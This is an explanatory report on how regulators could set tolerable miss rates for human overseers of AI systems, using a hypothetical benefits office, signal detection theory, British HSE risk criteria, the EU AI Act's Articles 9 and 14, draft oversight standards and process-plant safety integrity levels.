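# How regulators could set tolerable miss rates for human oversight of AI

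## Misses, false alarms and tolerable risk

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system in use and can disregard its output, correct it or stop the system. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Company policies go further on paper by promising that a person reviews every output before it reaches a customer, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) notes. These promises rarely include a figure for how many wrong outputs the person may let through. Regulators set figures for detection in some other fields, including cancer screening, and could in principle do the same for people who oversee AI.

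In an invented example, an officer in a benefits office must approve or overturn each of the 1,000 recommendations that an AI system makes on claims every month. The officer opens every one, so the office can truthfully report that a human reviews every case, but it could report the same if the officer just clicked "approve" each time. The approval rate is not much more informative. If 50 of the recommendations are wrong, an officer who overturns exactly those 50 will have approved 95 per cent. An officer who overturns 50 at random will have the same approval rate, but will catch only two or three of the errors and wrongly overturn 47 or 48 sound recommendations.

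The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a tool that police in Durham, in the north of England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. They weren't necessarily wrong to do so, since officers should follow a good tool. Judging their oversight would require knowing what they did when the tool erred. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also define effective oversight by its results. They measure how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and warn that having an overseer doesn't guarantee either reduction.

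### Four outcomes

Each recommendation is either wrong or sound, and the officer either overturns it or approves it. A month's work might look like this:

| | Officer overturns | Officer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | 30 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 50 |
| Recommendation is sound | 19 (false alarms) | 931 (correct acceptances) | 950 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of cases that called for action, here 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. Medical statisticians usually quote the complement, sensitivity, which is 60 per cent here. The false alarm rate is the share of sound recommendations that the officer overturns, 19 out of 950, or 2 per cent. Prevalence is the share of all recommendations that are wrong, 5 per cent. The denominator matters because an office that wanted to look good could divide the 20 misses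 by all 1,000 cases and report an error rate of 2 per cent.

In the table, this officer's oversight reduces the number of claimants who get a wrong decision only from 50 to 39, even though the officer catches most of the AI's mistakes. The officer misses 20 of the AI's 50 errors and adds 19 new ones, assuming that overturning a sound recommendation produces a wrong decision.

A miss can happen because the officer doesn't notice an error, or because the officer notices it and doesn't act. The EDPS points out that operators sometimes see a problem but leave the output alone because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. The miss rate counts both kinds of failure, as a regulator would want, because they harm the claimant equally.

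One cause of misses is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found the term in decades of psychological research, much of it on aviation. They believe Article 14 of the Act is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among the experienced radiologists.

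### Discrimination and threshold

Two officers with the same miss rate may have different problems. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to distinguish these problems. The theory splits a person's performance into how well they can tell wrong outputs from sound ones and how readily they act on a suspicion. Langer and colleagues call the first "sensitivity", which could be confused with the medical statistic, so "discrimination" is a safer word. The second is the person's threshold, or response bias.

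In the simplest version, each recommendation leaves the officer with some amount of evidence that it is wrong: a date that looks odd, an income that doesn't fit the rent. Sound recommendations produce a bell curve of evidence around a low average, and wrong ones produce a bell curve of the same width around a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the officer's discrimination, written d′. The officer acts whenever the evidence passes a threshold c, measured from the average for sound recommendations. Then

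miss rate = Φ(c − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The officer in the table has a d′ of about 2.3 and a threshold of about 2.1. Now suppose that a regulator demands fewer misses and the officer gets no extra time, training or information. Only the threshold can move:

| Miss rate | Errors left standing (of 50) | Sound recommendations overturned (of 950) | Cost of a miss, in false alarms, that would justify this threshold |
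|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 19 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 5 | 145 | about 25 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 482 | about 280 |

The last column comes from a standard result, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper by staff of a commercial test developer, applies to people checking AI work. A person should act when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to come from a wrong output than from a sound one. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, the ratio at which to act is

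(sound outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If there are 19 sound recommendations for every wrong one, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the officer should overturn a recommendation only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is sound. The worse a miss is relative to a false alarm, the lower that ratio should be. A limit on the miss rate therefore implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is, even if the regulator hasn't considered it. Requiring a 1 per cent miss rate from this officer makes sense only if leaving one error in place is about as bad as overturning 280 sound recommendations. These figures are illustrative, because real evidence won't follow two neat bell curves, but anyone whose ability to tell wrong recommendations from sound ones stays fixed can reduce misses only by accepting more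 false alarms.

An officer can meet any limit on misses by overturning all 1,000 recommendations, which gives a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100 per cent. If overturning a recommendation means sending the claim to a colleague for a full decision by hand, this may harm nobody, but the office has in effect switched the AI off while still paying for it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* observes that a test also rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors a person catches. It recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors and scoring false alarms as well. A regulator who limits misses therefore needs to limit false alarms too, or at least record them.

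To reduce misses without adding false alarms, the officer needs better discrimination. Reaching 1 per cent misses while keeping false alarms at 2 per cent would take a d′ of about 4.4, nearly double the present figure. According to Gaube and colleagues, discrimination depends on whether the relevant information reaches the overseer, and whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Automation bias can affect the threshold, as when an officer sees the odd date but trusts the system anyway, or it can reduce discrimination, as when an officer has stopped opening the documents. Laux and Ruschemeier report that researchers often treat the bias as a lapse of attention. Telling an officer who no longer opens the documents to be more suspicious would mostly add false alarms.

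### From tolerable harm to a miss rate

A miss rate says nothing about harm until one knows how many errors there are to miss and what each of them does. The basic relation is

expected harm per year = cases per year × AI error rate × miss rate × harm per missed error

and it rearranges to give the limit:

highest tolerable miss rate = tolerable harm per year ÷ (cases per year × AI error rate × harm per missed error)

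The benefits office handles 12,000 claims a year, and the AI makes the wrong recommendation on 5 per cent of them, or 600. At a 40 per cent miss rate, reviewers fail to catch 240 of these errors. If a regulator treats every wrong decision as equally harmful and would tolerate 60 a year, the highest tolerable miss rate is 60 ÷ 600, or 10 per cent.

That answer applies only to this office and this system. If the AI's error rate dropped to 0.5 per cent, only 60 recommendations a year would be wrong, the limit on the miss rate would rise to 100 per cent, and the office could meet it without an overseer. If the office took on ten times as many claims and the regulator still tolerated only 60 wrong decisions, the limit would fall to 1 per cent, which the officer could reach only by overturning half of the sound recommendations. A single limit for every use of AI would therefore be far too strict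 for some uses and far too loose for others. A more accurate AI also has a drawback for the overseer, because people pay less attention when the thing they are looking for is rare, a problem that airport security has also faced.

The relation ignores the harm from false alarms, which in this office cause another 228 wrong decisions a year. One can include this harm by adding the term sound cases × false alarm rate × harm per false alarm. "Harm per missed error" must also refer to the errors that people actually miss. These may be milder than the average error, if serious errors are also more obvious, or they may be worse.

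Prevalence also distorts comparisons between offices. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), on choosing which AI answers to send for review, derives a formula for the error rate among the answers that go out unchecked. For the benefits office, the same formula divides prevalence times miss rate by the share approved, so the error rate among approved decisions is 0.05 × 0.4 ÷ 0.951, or 2.1 per cent. If another office's AI was wrong twice as often but its officer missed half as large a share of the errors, the error rate among its approved decisions would be very similar, even though its officer was a much better overseer. An inspector who looked only at approved decisions couldn't tell the two offices apart.

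### Where a tolerable risk comes from

Everything in the division above can be measured except the tolerable harm, which somebody has to choose. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, explained how it makes such choices in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). HSE calls a risk tolerable if society is willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, and is confident that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. It adds that tolerable does not mean acceptable, and that some people may object to having the risk imposed on them.

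HSE normally treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the benefits. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable" and would not usually ask for further action to reduce it.

HSE defends the lowest line mainly by comparing it with risks that people already run. It puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and notes that using gas or electricity involves a risk of around 1 in a million or more. HSE published the first version of its tolerability document in 1988 to compare the risks of nuclear power with other risks. For the benefits office, the obvious comparison is with the number of wrong decisions its staff made before it adopted the AI. That is a sensible starting point, but if the office used to perform badly, the new limit would allow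 the same failures.

A regulator could also use costs and benefits to set a tolerable miss rate, by finding the point at which another minute of checking costs more than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a small example, in which the reviewer was itself an AI model. The experimenters counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. Nine lookups covered a whole draft and took 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only when the stated error rate exceeded 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5 per cent. One lookup caught 32 per cent of the planted defects, three caught 48 per cent and nine caught them all. HSE objects to relying on this calculation alone because it sets no upper bound on harm. If checking is expensive enough, any amount of harm to the people affected can be counted as worth it.

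Some figures rest on judgement. HSE holds that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion goes back to studies of the installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the results, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. An expert committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods. The limit therefore began as a political decision about one place, and HSE warned that it might not suit burst dams or crowds in stadiums.

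Between the upper and lower lines, British practice relies on a duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes this as an advantage because HSE can set goals for companies instead of prescribing what they do. Applied to human oversight, the principle would require offices to keep reducing their miss rates even when they were already below the maximum. An office that missed 8 per cent, under a limit of 10, would still have to add a second check if the check was cheap. HSE says that its own upper limits are rarely the binding constraint. In 1999/2000 the death rate in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (sea fishing excluded) was about 1 in 13,000, far below the 1 in 1,000 line. HSE also calls the numbers guidelines,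 to be read with common sense. It still relies on the framework, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation makes the same idea central to its own in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making*.

An AI regulator can't borrow HSE's numbers. HSE proposed them only for a few kinds of risk, mainly death, and there is no agreed limit equivalent to 1 in 10,000 for wrongly refused benefits. Laux and Ruschemeier note a similar gap in the AI Act, which gives no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment is unacceptable.

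### How many tests a limit needs

Checking whether the officer meets the limit requires counting misses in a sample of recommendations known to be wrong. A perfect score on a small sample is only weak evidence, because an officer whose true miss rate is 10 per cent will catch ten errors out of ten about one time in three.

An officer with miss rate p catches all of n errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest miss rate compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a perfect score, which is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, taken from the statistician Hanley, to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new technique and were inclined to call it safe. The rule works for n above 30. Smaller samples need the exact formula and give very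 weak assurance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that five clean runs show only that a rate is below 45 per cent. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second model rechecked 40 judgements and found no disagreement. This still left an upper limit of about 7 per cent, when the error rate of interest was nearer 0.5 per cent.

To show a miss rate below 10 per cent, the officer must catch all of about 30 errors. To show one below 1 per cent, the officer must catch all of 300. A single miss raises the number of errors needed by more than half, to about 47 for the 10 per cent limit. These figures count only wrong recommendations. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the officer would need six months of ordinary work to meet 300 of them, and somebody else would have to re-examine all 6,000 claims to find the errors. Planting known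 errors in the officer's queue is much quicker.

Either method needs a correct answer to score against. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that the true outcome will be difficult or impossible to establish for many oversight decisions. In benefits cases, a second expert can usually work out the answer by applying the rules to the file. It is harder to determine whether an AI system ranked a job applicant fairly because, as Langer and colleagues point out, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness.

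## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets no limit on how often an overseer may miss an error. Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, requires more than the presence of a person, and other articles come closer to setting a numerical limit. The high-risk category includes many uses of AI in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, and very probably the system in the benefits office.

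Article 14 does not bind anyone yet, so no regulator has had to decide in a real case what effective oversight means. The Act began to apply in general on 2 August 2026, but in July an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

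### The clauses of Article 14

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops or commissions an AI system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

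The word "effectively" must add something. Suppose the benefits officer's screen showed only a name, an amount and an "Approve" button. The officer would be present for every decision, but nothing on the screen would help tell a wrong recommendation from a sound one. That would hardly be a system people can effectively oversee. Still, the paragraph is about what the design makes possible, and it does not define effectiveness. A well-designed system could satisfy it even if the officer just clicked "Approve" a thousand times a month.

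Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This supports judging oversight by its results, as Gaube and colleagues do, because a person who catches no errors does not prevent any harm. But the duty is only to aim at that result, and "minimise", taken literally, would require fewer misses however low the rate already was. The British duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable also pushes companies to keep reducing risk, but it includes a test for when they may stop.

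Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. This is consistent with the arithmetic of miss rates but hard to reconcile with a single rate for all high-risk systems. The provider can build the measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. In the benefits office, the provider might build in a warning for when the income on the form doesn't match the tax record. The deployer could be asked to cap how many claims an officer checks in a day.

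Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. The provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, with a view to detecting and dealing with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
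- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Most of these correspond to causes of misses. Understanding the system and interpreting its output should improve an officer's discrimination between right and wrong outputs. Awareness of automation bias may lower the threshold at which the officer acts, and the powers to override and stop let the officer act on a suspicion. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues similarly matched a nearly final text of the Act to their own conditions for effective oversight. They treat the powers to change an output or stop the system as "causal power", and the knowledge needed for an informed decision as "epistemic access". They add that automation bias might interfere with a further condition, that the overseer has fitting intentions. These are conditions for good detection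 and don't measure it, so an officer could have the power, the knowledge and the right intentions and still miss 40 per cent of the errors.

The clause on automation bias is especially undemanding. It requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but not to show that overseers resist it. An officer could describe the bias correctly in a training quiz and still approve a wrong recommendation.

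Article 14 mentions detection only in its clause on monitoring, which covers anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. It isn't clear that these include ordinary errors. If the provider has said that the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, one wrong recommendation in 20 is expected performance. A regulator who wanted to apply Article 14 to such errors would do better to rely on the power to override an output "in any particular situation", because an officer can use that power sensibly only after recognising that the output is wrong. The only number the article sets is in paragraph 5, which requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification.

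### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A benefits office would breach this rule if it assigned oversight to an untrained temp, or to a clerk whose manager forbade overturning the system's decisions, even if someone opened every file.

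It is less clear whether "support" covers workload. The word could reasonably include enough time to read a claim, but Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. An office that allowed 30 seconds per claim might argue that staffing was its own decision. Its position would be much weaker if the provider's instructions set a minimum time, because it would then also be ignoring those instructions.

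The provider chooses what the officer sees, and the deployer chooses the officer, the training and the caseload, so it is awkward to hold only one of them to a miss rate. If regulators set a limit only for providers, they would be measuring how test users performed before the sale, perhaps under much better conditions than in the real office. Applying the limit only to deployers would make them responsible for misses caused by screens they didn't design.

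Deployers must also monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep the system's automatically generated logs, normally for at least six months. None of these duties involves measuring misses. Logs could show that the officer overturned 49 of 1,000 recommendations in a month, but someone would have to re-examine the claims to find that 20 of the 951 approved recommendations were wrong. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends in its guide to human oversight that the system record its proposal and the person's final decision, which would at least preserve the material for a re-examination.

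### Thresholds, and whether they cover oversight

The Act comes nearest to setting a numerical limit in Article 9, on risk management. Paragraph 8 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9*. This is straightforward for the AI alone. The provider of the benefits system could require at least 95 per cent of its recommendations to be right, then test whether they are.

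Article 9(8) arguably already requires a threshold for oversight. Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that the system complies with every requirement in its section of the Act, which includes Article 14. So the provider must test whether people can effectively oversee the system, and Article 9(8) requires it to set the metrics and thresholds beforehand. An obvious metric is the share of wrong outputs that people detect when they use the system. If the provider adopts it, the threshold limits the miss rate.

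Article 9(5) strengthens the argument by requiring that the residual risk, which remains after all the controls, be "judged to be acceptable". Human oversight is one of those controls, given its purpose under Article 14(2). The benefits system produces 600 wrong recommendations a year, and an officer who misses 40 per cent of them lets 240 through. If a provider thinks that 240 wrong decisions would be acceptable but 600 would not, its whole case depends on the miss rate, and it ought to have evidence for that rate. Without such evidence, it should arguably assume that the officer catches nothing.

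Article 14(1) requires an AI system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. A provider can test this by having people use the interface, much as a manufacturer tests whether people can use a machine's controls. This weakens any objection from a provider that Article 9(8) is about testing AI systems and that the officer isn't part of the system.

Article 9(3) is a more serious obstacle, because it confines Article 9 to risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce or eliminate. If officers miss errors because the screen hides the claimant's income, the provider can redesign the screen, but if the cause is a manager who gives them 400 claims a day, the provider can do little except put a warning in the instructions. The argument therefore leaves out many of the misses that come from staffing. The provider still can't assume ideal users,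 because Article 9(5) requires it to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use.

Even if the argument succeeds, the provider still chooses the detection threshold. It could require test users to catch half of the errors, find that they catch 55 per cent, and declare the test passed. A regulator could reply that the threshold was inappropriate or the remaining risk unacceptable, but the Act sets no maximum miss rate to support that objection. The provider might also avoid a detection threshold altogether by testing each part of Article 14 separately, checking that the stop button works, that the override works and that the manual explains automation bias. That seems a poor reading of "effectively", but nothing in the wording of Article 9 clearly excludes it. On balance, the Act still gives a regulator good grounds to ask a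 provider for its evidence on detection.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes the provider declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Its *Article 13*, on information for deployers, also lists accuracy among the things the instructions should cover. The benefits office would need the declared accuracy to work out a tolerable miss rate, and could rely on it only if the office's claims resembled the ones in the provider's tests.

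The declared figure describes the AI alone. The Act does not require the provider to declare how many of the AI's errors people caught in testing, which the office would probably find just as useful. Under Article 15(2), the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The Commission may be able to count overseers' detection of errors among those metrics if it chooses.

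### The draft standards

Much of the missing detail may come from harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and a system that meets one is presumed to comply with the law once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

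The draft standard on oversight is prEN 18229-3. It covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, according to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a notice from the British standards body BSI. The standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector.

DIN, the German standards body, has published the draft's table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It includes clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on overload and conflict, and on situations in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. These subjects matter for miss rates because even a well-trained person will miss things when given too little time or too many alerts. The draft also separates oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. A miss means approving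 a wrong decision in the first, ignoring an alert in the second, and failing to notice a problem in the third.

Two other headings, "Limitations on residual risk" and "Testing for automation bias", are closer to a numerical limit. The first is in the part on measures that deployers carry out. The testing clause must be short, since it shares a single page with four other headings. The headings don't show whether the limits on residual risk are numerical, whether the testing has a pass mark, or who has to carry it out. DIN sells the draft from €105.20.

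The German public enquiry on the draft standard prEN 18229-3 closed on 7 October 2026, the deadline set by DIN. Two weeks later, the European Parliament's timeline still listed every AI Act standard except the one on quality management as under development. Publication could follow fairly quickly after a positive result, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced an exceptional and temporary procedure for AI standards that lets them skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. If they use it for prEN 18229-3, any request made in the enquiry for a pass mark in the automation bias test, or for a better one, would have to wait for the second edition.

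Outsiders have had trouble following the development of EU standards for AI. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a separate guidance document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the enquiry on the draft. Luxembourg's standards portal still listed the document as under development in July 2026 (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). Following it would not by itself give a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because only a harmonised European standard can do that.

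### Checklists and empirical tests

Whatever the standards contain, somebody will have to check compliance with Article 14. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expected methods to fall somewhere between simple checklists and empirical tests of how well people oversee a particular system. Their checklist items, beside the kind of test that would examine the same ability, look like this:

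| What Article 14(4) covers | Checklist item | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system's limitations | The overseer has had adequate training | The overseer finds the wrong outputs in a set with known answers |
| Awareness of automation bias | Someone has told the overseer about the bias | The overseer does as well when the AI is wrong as when working without it |
| Stopping the system | There is a stop button | The overseer presses it in time when a simulated system fails |

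Only the empirical column could produce a miss rate. The benefits officer who approves everything could satisfy every item in the checklist column. But an auditor can tick those items in an afternoon and use the same list for many offices. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) takes the checklist approach, turning Article 14 into a series of checks, such as confirming that a human operator can take control of the system at any time.

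Langer, Lazar and Baum doubt that checklists can ever be complete, since one can always add items about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. But they think replacing checklists with empirical testing would be hard too. Testing takes people who know how to run and interpret user studies, and a result from one setting may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Some requirements, such as fairness, also lack a correct answer to test against. The authors worry that testing could put an undue burden on providers and deployers, but they think vague requirements also do harm by leaving firms, especially small ones, unsure whether they comply. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best possible.

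They suggest combining the methods, for instance by calling for an empirical test when a checklist is inconclusive. That would save money, but it would miss the most worrying case. An office with good manuals, trained staff, a working stop button and an officer who approves everything would clearly pass the checklist, so it wouldn't be tested. It would be better to choose offices for empirical testing by the harm a miss could do, and to add a few at random.

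AESIA's guide describes a version of such a test that needs fairly few resources. The guide, which the agency revised in December 2025, is not legally binding and presents the test as an option. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The deployer switches it on before the system goes live, or later as a training exercise, and analyses how people respond. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments, with data and cases like those in real use, because a deliberate error in the live system could lead to a real mistake.

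In one of its examples, which resembles the benefits office case, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official must spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and give the correct range. In another, a doctor must reject an unsuitable insulin dose and enter the right one. This is stricter than counting misses, because an official who overturned the proposal but then chose another wrong amount would also fail.

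The guide doesn't set a pass mark or specify how many errors to plant, how often they should appear or what to do about an official who rejects sound proposals. A deployer could therefore plant five errors, see the official catch all five and conclude that oversight works, although it takes about 30 errors to show a miss rate below 10 per cent. At the real system's error rate of 5 per cent, a test with 30 errors would need 600 cases, which is more than half a month of the benefits officer's normal work. The deployer could shorten the test to 60 cases by making half of them wrong, but people look harder when errors are common, so the result would probably overstate how well the officer catches errors in normal work.

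## Process plants: safety integrity levels and the operator who answers an alarm

Refineries, chemical works and fuel depots already use the kind of number that Article 14 lacks. Where a plant's safety depends partly on an operator answering an alarm, engineers assign a probability that the operator will fail to answer it and design the plant's other protections around that figure. The usual figure is 0.1, or one failure in ten.

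### From a tolerable accident rate to a required reliability

The IEC 61508 standard covers safety systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable equipment in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. A company takes a tolerable accident rate from its own criteria or its regulator's, since neither standard sets one. It then uses the standards to convert that rate into a required reliability for each safety function, such as stopping the flow into a tank that is nearly full.

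For functions that come into use no more than once a year, engineers express reliability as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safeguard fails when the plant needs it. If the safeguard is a person, this is the miss rate under another name. The required PFD comes from the same division that gave the benefits office its limit:

required PFD = tolerable accidents per year ÷ demands per year

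Suppose that faults and mistakes threaten to overfill a petrol tank once in ten years, and that the company would tolerate an actual overfill at a frequency of 5 in 100,000 a year, or once in 20,000 years. The required PFD is 0.00005 ÷ 0.1, or 0.0005, so the safeguards together may fail only once in 2,000 demands. IEC 61508 sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | PFD | Reduction in accident frequency |
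|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

An automatic trip, which shuts the inlet valve when a sensor detects a high level, would need a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3, if it were the only safeguard. If an operator also responds to an alarm by closing the valve by hand, and fails one time in ten, the trip only has to handle the demands the operator misses. Its PFD can then rise to 0.0005 ÷ 0.1, or 0.005, which is SIL 2. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for backup components, fault detection and software development, so the company has a financial reason to claim a failure probability of 0.1 for the operator.

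The depot will probably never find out if the credit was wrong. An operator who failed half the time would raise the overfill frequency to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.005 per year, or once in 4,000 years. That is five times the tolerable rate, but still too rare to detect over a depot's lifetime.

The trip's own figure is easier to defend. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives the simplified formula that engineers use for equipment:

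average PFD = rate of undetected dangerous failures × test interval ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a part that breaks silently between tests will, on average, have been broken for half the interval. A trip that fails this way once in 100 years and is tested every year has an average PFD of 0.005, exactly what the tank needs. If it were tested every four years, its PFD would be 0.02 and it would drop to SIL 1. Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, notes that it is difficult to establish whether an operator remains as reliable as originally estimated. For an operator, the equivalent of the yearly test would be a drill or a planted error.

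### The 0.1 credit

If a safety function needs an operator to act, HSE treats the operator as part of the safety system. Its guidance on control systems gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. According to the guidance, a company may achieve 0.01, but no better, if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps monitoring and reviewing them. By these figures, a function that depends on a person can't get beyond SIL 1, however good the equipment is.

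IEC 61511 requires more work from a company that claims a failure probability below 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. Its guidance, quoted in the Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012), lets a company claim that the response reduces risk by a factor of up to 10 without meeting the full standard. The company must still document the response, show that there is time for it and ensure that the operator is trained. If it claims more than a factor of 10, everything from the sensor, through the alarm and the operator, to the valve must comply with the standard.

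HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (updated December 2020) also divides alarms at a PFD of 0.1. Alarms with a PFD of 0.1 or more are "low integrity safety instrumented alarm functions", and those below 0.1 are "safety instrumented alarm functions". Both are "highly managed" alarms, which need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than ordinary alarms. The guidance expressly does not specify what reliability a company should assign to an operator, because the methods for estimating it require expertise and can be misused.

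HSE gave a figure for operators in one document and chose not to in a later one. The two documents are compatible if 0.1 is a limit on what a company may assume without extra justification, rather than a finding about how often operators fail. Aviation regulators have not been willing to set even this kind of limit for pilots.

For safety alarms, HSE repeats conditions from a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, an industry body that published the guide's fourth edition in 2024. The alarm should be independent of the process control system. It should have the highest priority, look different from other alarms and stay visible while it is active. The operator should have a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and be trained in it. The company should state the workload and performance it claims for the operator, and verify both.

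According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, an alarm level should leave the operator enough time to finish responding before the situation gets worse. If the operator needs twelve minutes to walk to the valve, an alarm that sounds ten minutes before a tank overflows is too late to prevent the overflow.

Competence and time don't help if the equipment fails, and the Energy Institute notes that a person's failure to respond is only one part of the probability of failure on demand. If the sensor and the valve each fail 2 per cent of the time and the operator 10 per cent, the whole function fails 1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.98), or 13.6 per cent of the time. To claim 10 per cent for the whole function, the company would need an operator who failed less often than that. Likewise, a benefits officer who notices a wrong recommendation doesn't prevent any harm if the override button doesn't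 work.

Like a miss rate, a PFD does not include false alarms, so a trip that often shut the valve unnecessarily could still have an excellent PFD. HSE deals with false alarms through good practice instead of a numerical limit. It tells companies not to set alarms for things that don't deserve an operator's attention, and to monitor the rate of alarms, nuisance alarms, response times and workload. An AI regulator would want much the same information about an office where software flags doubtful cases.

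### When the operator doesn't count

Many companies set a SIL by layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They take the frequency of each event that could start an accident, multiply it by the PFD of every safeguard that could prevent the accident, and compare the result with the target. The tank calculation was a small LOPA. Multiplying the PFDs is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

Suppose that the operator's alarm and the automatic trip use the same gauge, which sticks on 1 per cent of demands. When it sticks, neither the alarm nor the trip activates. The tank will overflow at least once in 1,000 years, 20 times the tolerable rate, even though each safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) looks acceptable on its own.

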